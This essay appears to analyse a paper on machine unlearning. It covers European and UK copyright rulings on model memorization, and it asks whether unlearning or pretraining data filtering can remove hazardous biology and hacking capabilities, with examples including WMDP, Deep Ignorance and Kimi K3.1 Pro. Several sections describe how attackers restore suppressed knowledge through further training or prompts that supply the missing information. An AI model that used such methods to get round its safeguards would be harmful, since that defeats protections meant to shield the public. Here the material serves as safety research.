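On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court upheld a claim by the German music rights society GEMA against OpenAI over song lyrics. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, reports that the court found that both the model's memorization of the lyrics and its delivery of them to users counted as reproduction. The court applied German law's exception for text and data mining to copying for the training dataset but not to the training of the model itself.

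A developer who follows this reasoning can't rely on suppression alone. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the court recognized how hard it is to remove training data from a model but still required providers to prevent further infringement. The law firm suggests combining filters, internal guidelines, and licenses or retraining for future versions. Of these, only a license or retraining deals with the copy inside the model. Retraining would also have to exclude near copies of the lyrics, and popular lyrics probably appear on many websites.

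OpenAI's appeal was still pending on July 31, 2026, when the same court largely ruled for GEMA against the AI music company Suno. According to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on a German music site, the case concerned six songs, including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". Suno may not reproduce them or use them to train its model without permission. Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reports that Suno also has to pay damages, though according to *KI-Urteil* the court hasn't yet decided on any payment. The judgment isn't final. Since no filter can satisfy a ban on using songs in training, such a ban points directly to removal, at least for future models.

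A week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London reached a different result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Tobitt (2025) reported that Getty, a photo agency, dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It still claimed that Stability AI had imported an "infringing copy", the parameters of its image generator Stable Diffusion. Sookman (2025), in *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, explains that Getty called the parameters an infringing copy because making them in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright, and didn't try to show that they contained its photographs. The court held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and found that the parameters had never stored one.

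The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich court found that the model had memorized particular lyrics. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, according to Adde (2026), the London court found no stored photographs on the evidence before it. The results might have been closer with different models or better evidence of memorization. Under the London ruling, training on a photograph gives no reason to remove it from an imported model that doesn't store it.

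That could change. Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* covers the 2026 Court of Appeal hearing. If the court accepts Getty's argument, infringement would depend on how the developer made the model. Retraining without the photographs would then help, but a filter or proof that the model memorized nothing would not. However, Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that Stability AI brings the parameters into the UK only for the downloadable version. The web version runs on servers abroad and would presumably not infringe, so a company might move its model abroad instead of retraining it.

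Other courts may focus on outputs. In the American case *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge considered whether copying during training was fair use and didn't analyze the parameters as copies, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's top court has suggested Google could be liable for copyright-infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot. Suppression would directly address liability for outputs.

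### Reasonable efforts

Given such differences, Cooper and colleagues sensibly advise testing each unlearning method against one specific law. A filter could satisfy CNIL in one case and still leave a developer liable in Munich. The advice also rules out the claim, common in research papers, that a method makes models comply with "privacy" or "copyright" in general.

They also want judges and regulators to define reasonable best efforts for each situation. For example, a regulator might expect a company to remove specific training data and suppress related outputs. If the company took these steps, the regulator would not seek huge fines just because the model still produced something similar.

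Such a standard could be too lenient on developers. The developer knows the most about the feasibility and cost of a remedy, and has an interest in calling it unreasonable. Retraining also gets more expensive as models grow, so the companies with the largest models would have the best excuse not to retrain. The public figure in CNIL's example already loses for this reason. A developer that kept poor records of its training data could also truthfully say that it can't find someone's data.

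If the law instead demanded perfect removal or suppression, developers could comply only by giving up the model, and those who couldn't fully succeed would have little reason to try. A better safeguard is to judge efforts by measured results. The EU court's test for search engines already does this in part, because it depends on whether the measures seriously discourage people from finding the links. A regulator could likewise set a maximum recovery rate for suppressed data, have outsiders test whether the model stays within it, and threaten to order the model deleted if it doesn't.

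## Can unlearning take dangerous capabilities out of a model?

Privacy and copyright disputes usually start from a particular person's data or a particular work, while safety concerns are about what a model could help someone do, such as build a weapon. Cooper and colleagues doubt that unlearning can remove such abilities. As an example of the opposite view, they quote the claim that unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities" from the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote for an international AI summit in Seoul. The experts' examples were abilities that would help people make explosives, biological weapons or chemical weapons, or carry out cyberattacks.

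The quotation leaves out the end of the passage, where the experts warned that unlearning methods are often not robust and may damage knowledge people want to keep.

Later editions moved closer to the critique. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) warned that current techniques "often suppress rather than fully remove" capabilities, so a model may seem to lack a harmful ability that is only hidden. It also expressed doubt that unlearning a harmful skill would stop a model from doing the same task by combining harmless ones. Yet the sentence after the first warning still states that unlearning can remove abilities useful for making weapons, so the passage is inconsistent.

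The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes unlearning mainly as suppression. It says the methods make models substantially safer, but that the effect has so far been hard to protect against tampering. The October 2025 version of the critique still objects to the 2024 wording, which the experts had revised nine months earlier.

### Why dangerous knowledge has no clear edge

Some hazardous material is easy to single out. Cooper and colleagues mention the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, which a developer could delete from the training data. But most dangerous abilities depend on latent information, meaning information that can be derived from what is in the data, and removal can't target it directly. For example, someone who knows high school chemistry can derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and deleting all high school chemistry would remove far more than those formulas.

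Users also bring their own knowledge. Suppose someone has a recipe for a toxic molecule but can't follow it. A model that never saw the recipe could still explain the difficult steps. Or the user may lack one detail about an ordinary chemical reaction, which nobody would think to delete from the model.

The same output can also be good or bad depending on what happens next. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a model that suggests molecules for new drugs, which is meant to make drug discovery possible with less expertise. The model can't establish whether a molecule is safe for people to take, so laboratory experiments and drug trials are still needed.

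*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) adds that unlearning removes knowledge for every user regardless of context, so a vaccine researcher loses access to it along with an attacker.

Like the paper's other arguments, this one rules out a guarantee but not a lower risk. Cooper and colleagues point out that a formula isn't enough to make a molecule. If the difficult steps require specialist details that appear in relatively few documents, a developer could leave those documents out and keep the school chemistry. Experiments are needed to find out whether dangerous knowledge is concentrated like this.

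### What a low test score means

Researchers usually measure hazardous knowledge with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge related to weapons and attacks but are meant to be harmless themselves. Researchers test a model before and after applying an unlearning method, and treat a fall in its score as a sign that the hazardous knowledge is gone. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the test together with an unlearning method, claimed that an unlearned model lacks the knowledge to help even if someone tricks it into answering.

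A lower score is weak evidence for that claim, partly because models can guess. The biology questions have four options, so random guessing gives 25%, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gives 46%.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest with a success rate of g. Its score is then

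k + (1 − k) × g.

A model that scores 50% has learned a third of the answers if it guesses the rest at random, but only about 7% if it guesses the rest by length. Suppose unlearning makes the model that guesses by length guess at random instead, but erases no facts. Its score falls from 50% to about 31%, which looks like a large loss of knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, dealt with this in two ways. They dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

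Better questions don't solve the other problems. A model can get the same low score whether knowledge has been removed or only suppressed, and Cooper and colleagues cite research in which suppressed knowledge of biological hazards returned after further training on unrelated, harmless material. They also note that multiple-choice questions don't allow for open-ended reasoning, or for a user who supplies the missing information. The test covers facts, but carrying out a biological attack would also take other abilities, which a model could have or lack whatever its score.

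### Leaving the material out before training

The best evidence against the pessimistic view comes from developers who keep hazardous material out of the training data. This counts as removal in Cooper and colleagues' terms, but it happens before the first training run instead of after a complaint. It has the same result as retraining from scratch, without training twice, but it can't be applied to a model that already exists.

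O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Their strict filter deleted every training document with at least two of these terms, removing 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents from the final stage and kept the harmless ones, so that stage lost only 4.96% of its documents. Running this program took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

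When the models couldn't compare the options, the filtered ones did about as well as random guessing. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than an unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a suppression method that trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. The researchers saw no overall loss of ability outside biology, but they warn that deleting so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

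The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training had withstood. Further training on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain. Producing the WMDP questions and their accompanying documents cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

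Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions and asked them with and without a scientific abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. This result supports the argument for "ununlearning", which Shumailov and colleagues had made without experiments. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented the models from using the abstracts, but every defense failed when the researchers combined further training with supplied text.

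O'Brien and colleagues argue that this weakness matters less if a user can easily find the text, because the model then adds little to what the user could read without it. That is a good answer for facts, but it doesn't cover someone who has a recipe they can't follow and needs the model to explain it.

The crude filter is the most interesting part of the experiment for the argument about boundaries. A list of keywords defines dangerous biology imprecisely, and this one certainly caught harmless documents, but it still worked, with little measured downside. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas general tendencies such as writing abusive text don't. Other researchers have tried filtering out toxic text, with much less durable results, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

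### Finer filters and newer methods

Deleting a whole document wastes useful text if only one paragraph is hazardous, and filtering by document can miss short passages in harmless documents. The language model GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep medicine out while keeping biology in. Medicine was a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject that overlaps with a useful one.

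The researchers compared how well the models predicted medical text. The largest model with token filtering did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and the researchers found no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

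This weakens the high school chemistry example, because medicine and biology overlap heavily and the filter still separated them fairly well. Rathi and Radford also found that an imperfect classifier can work if it errs on the side of deleting too much. But medical exams mostly test what a model knows. For Cooper and colleagues, the hardest cases are those where a capable model works something out from harmless premises, and a 1.8-billion-parameter model is a weak test of that.

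*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines filtering with suppression during training. It alternates ordinary training on filtered text with steps that push the model away from medical knowledge. To bring a one-billion-parameter model trained this way up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as with filtering alone. This complicates a strict preference for removal. The method lets unwanted text shape the parameters, so it doesn't count as removal, yet it made the knowledge harder to restore than filtering alone did.

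Another approach collects the unwanted knowledge in a small set of parameters during training, so that the developer can delete them later. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested this by removing Spanish, or the biology in Wikipedia, from models too small to show whether the method works at a billion parameters. The paper predicts the same weakness when a prompt supplies the information. An advantage is that one training run can produce two models, and a developer could give the complete one only to trusted users, as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out.

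Some developers of biological models already filter their training data. According to the same work, the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants, and those of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins.

### Hacking and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Cybersecurity should be harder to filter than virology, because a programmer who looks for weaknesses to repair needs much the same skills as one who looks for weaknesses to exploit. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an open question for data filtering.

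A commercial example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model of about three trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in October 2026. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (Reuters, 2026) describes the decision as coming amid growing fears of cyberattacks that use AI.

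The drop from 90.5% to 81% is the more useful comparison. The share of failed tasks doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, so the removal had some effect, but the model still passed about four in five tasks.

The comparison with K3 is harder to interpret because many things changed at once. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training across hundreds of subjects. Its score was 48 points higher than K3's, which is 83% of the 57.5-point gain it would have had without the removal. That could be because most hacking ability comes from general programming skill, as Cooper and colleagues would predict, but the filter may also have missed relevant material.

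Because K3.1 Pro builds on K3, removing data from the additional training couldn't erase anything K3 had already learned. The removal was therefore a weaker intervention than those in the experiments with small models, which filtered data from the beginning. The scores also don't show how easily someone could restore the lost ability, or how much the removal hurt the model's performance on legitimate security work. K3.1 Pro remained strong at programming, scoring 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. But Moonshot gives no score for a version without the removal.

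### Models that anyone can download

Moonshot AI announced that it would release the full weights, or parameters, of K3.1 Pro by November 4, 2026. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer control how people use them. A company that runs its own model can check each question and answer, suspend suspicious accounts, and update its filters when someone finds a way around them. Whoever runs an open-weight model decides whether to filter it. An honest company will add filters to protect its customers, but someone who wants harmful output will run the model without them.

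The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also stresses that the original developer can't take back a model after releasing it, and that people can modify it on their own computers, where nobody monitors them. If researchers later discover a dangerous ability, releasing a safer version doesn't remove the old copies.

Any lasting protection for an open-weight model therefore has to be in the parameters when the developer publishes them. Suppression methods change the parameters of a finished model, but attackers can undo them with a little further training. This makes filtering the data before training most valuable for open-weight models. Its main weakness is that the model can still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. This weakness is also worst in these models, because no one but the user sees the prompts. It can be useful to a company that runs its own model. O'Brien and colleagues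 suggest that such a company could train a model without the hazardous knowledge and let trusted users connect it to a database that contains that knowledge.

### "Everything but X"

Cooper and colleagues warn policymakers against expecting a model that can do "everything but X". They borrow the idea from the computer scientist Ed Felten, who called a similar hope about computers the "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer". A personal computer can run any program, so nobody can build one that runs everything except programs that infringe copyright without making it much less useful. They add that a machine with very few uses, such as a toaster, can't design a bioweapon.

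The comparison fits some abilities better than others. A computer can do a new task once someone installs the program for it, and a capable model is similar when a user puts the necessary text in the prompt. But a model also stores knowledge from its training data, and developers have made small models with very little medical knowledge that can still answer questions about biology. That is fairly close to "everything but X" when X is a body of facts. Nobody has come close when X is a skill such as hacking, which relies on most of the abilities that make a model good at programming.

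The paper also forecasts that technical solutions for unlearning are unlikely to improve significantly anytime soon. This has held up so far for methods that change a finished model. In November 2026 Glarou and Jaggi still wrote that an attacker can rapidly undo unlearning done after training, much as the international report had in January 2025.

If "unlearning" includes keeping data out of training, as the paper's account of removal suggests, the forecast was too pessimistic. *Deep Ignorance* appeared two months before the October 2025 version, and token filtering and suppression during training have since produced large gains. These gains come from models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, less than a four-hundredth the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and from harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. The trend with size is encouraging, but it would have to continue well beyond the sizes anyone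 has publicly tested.
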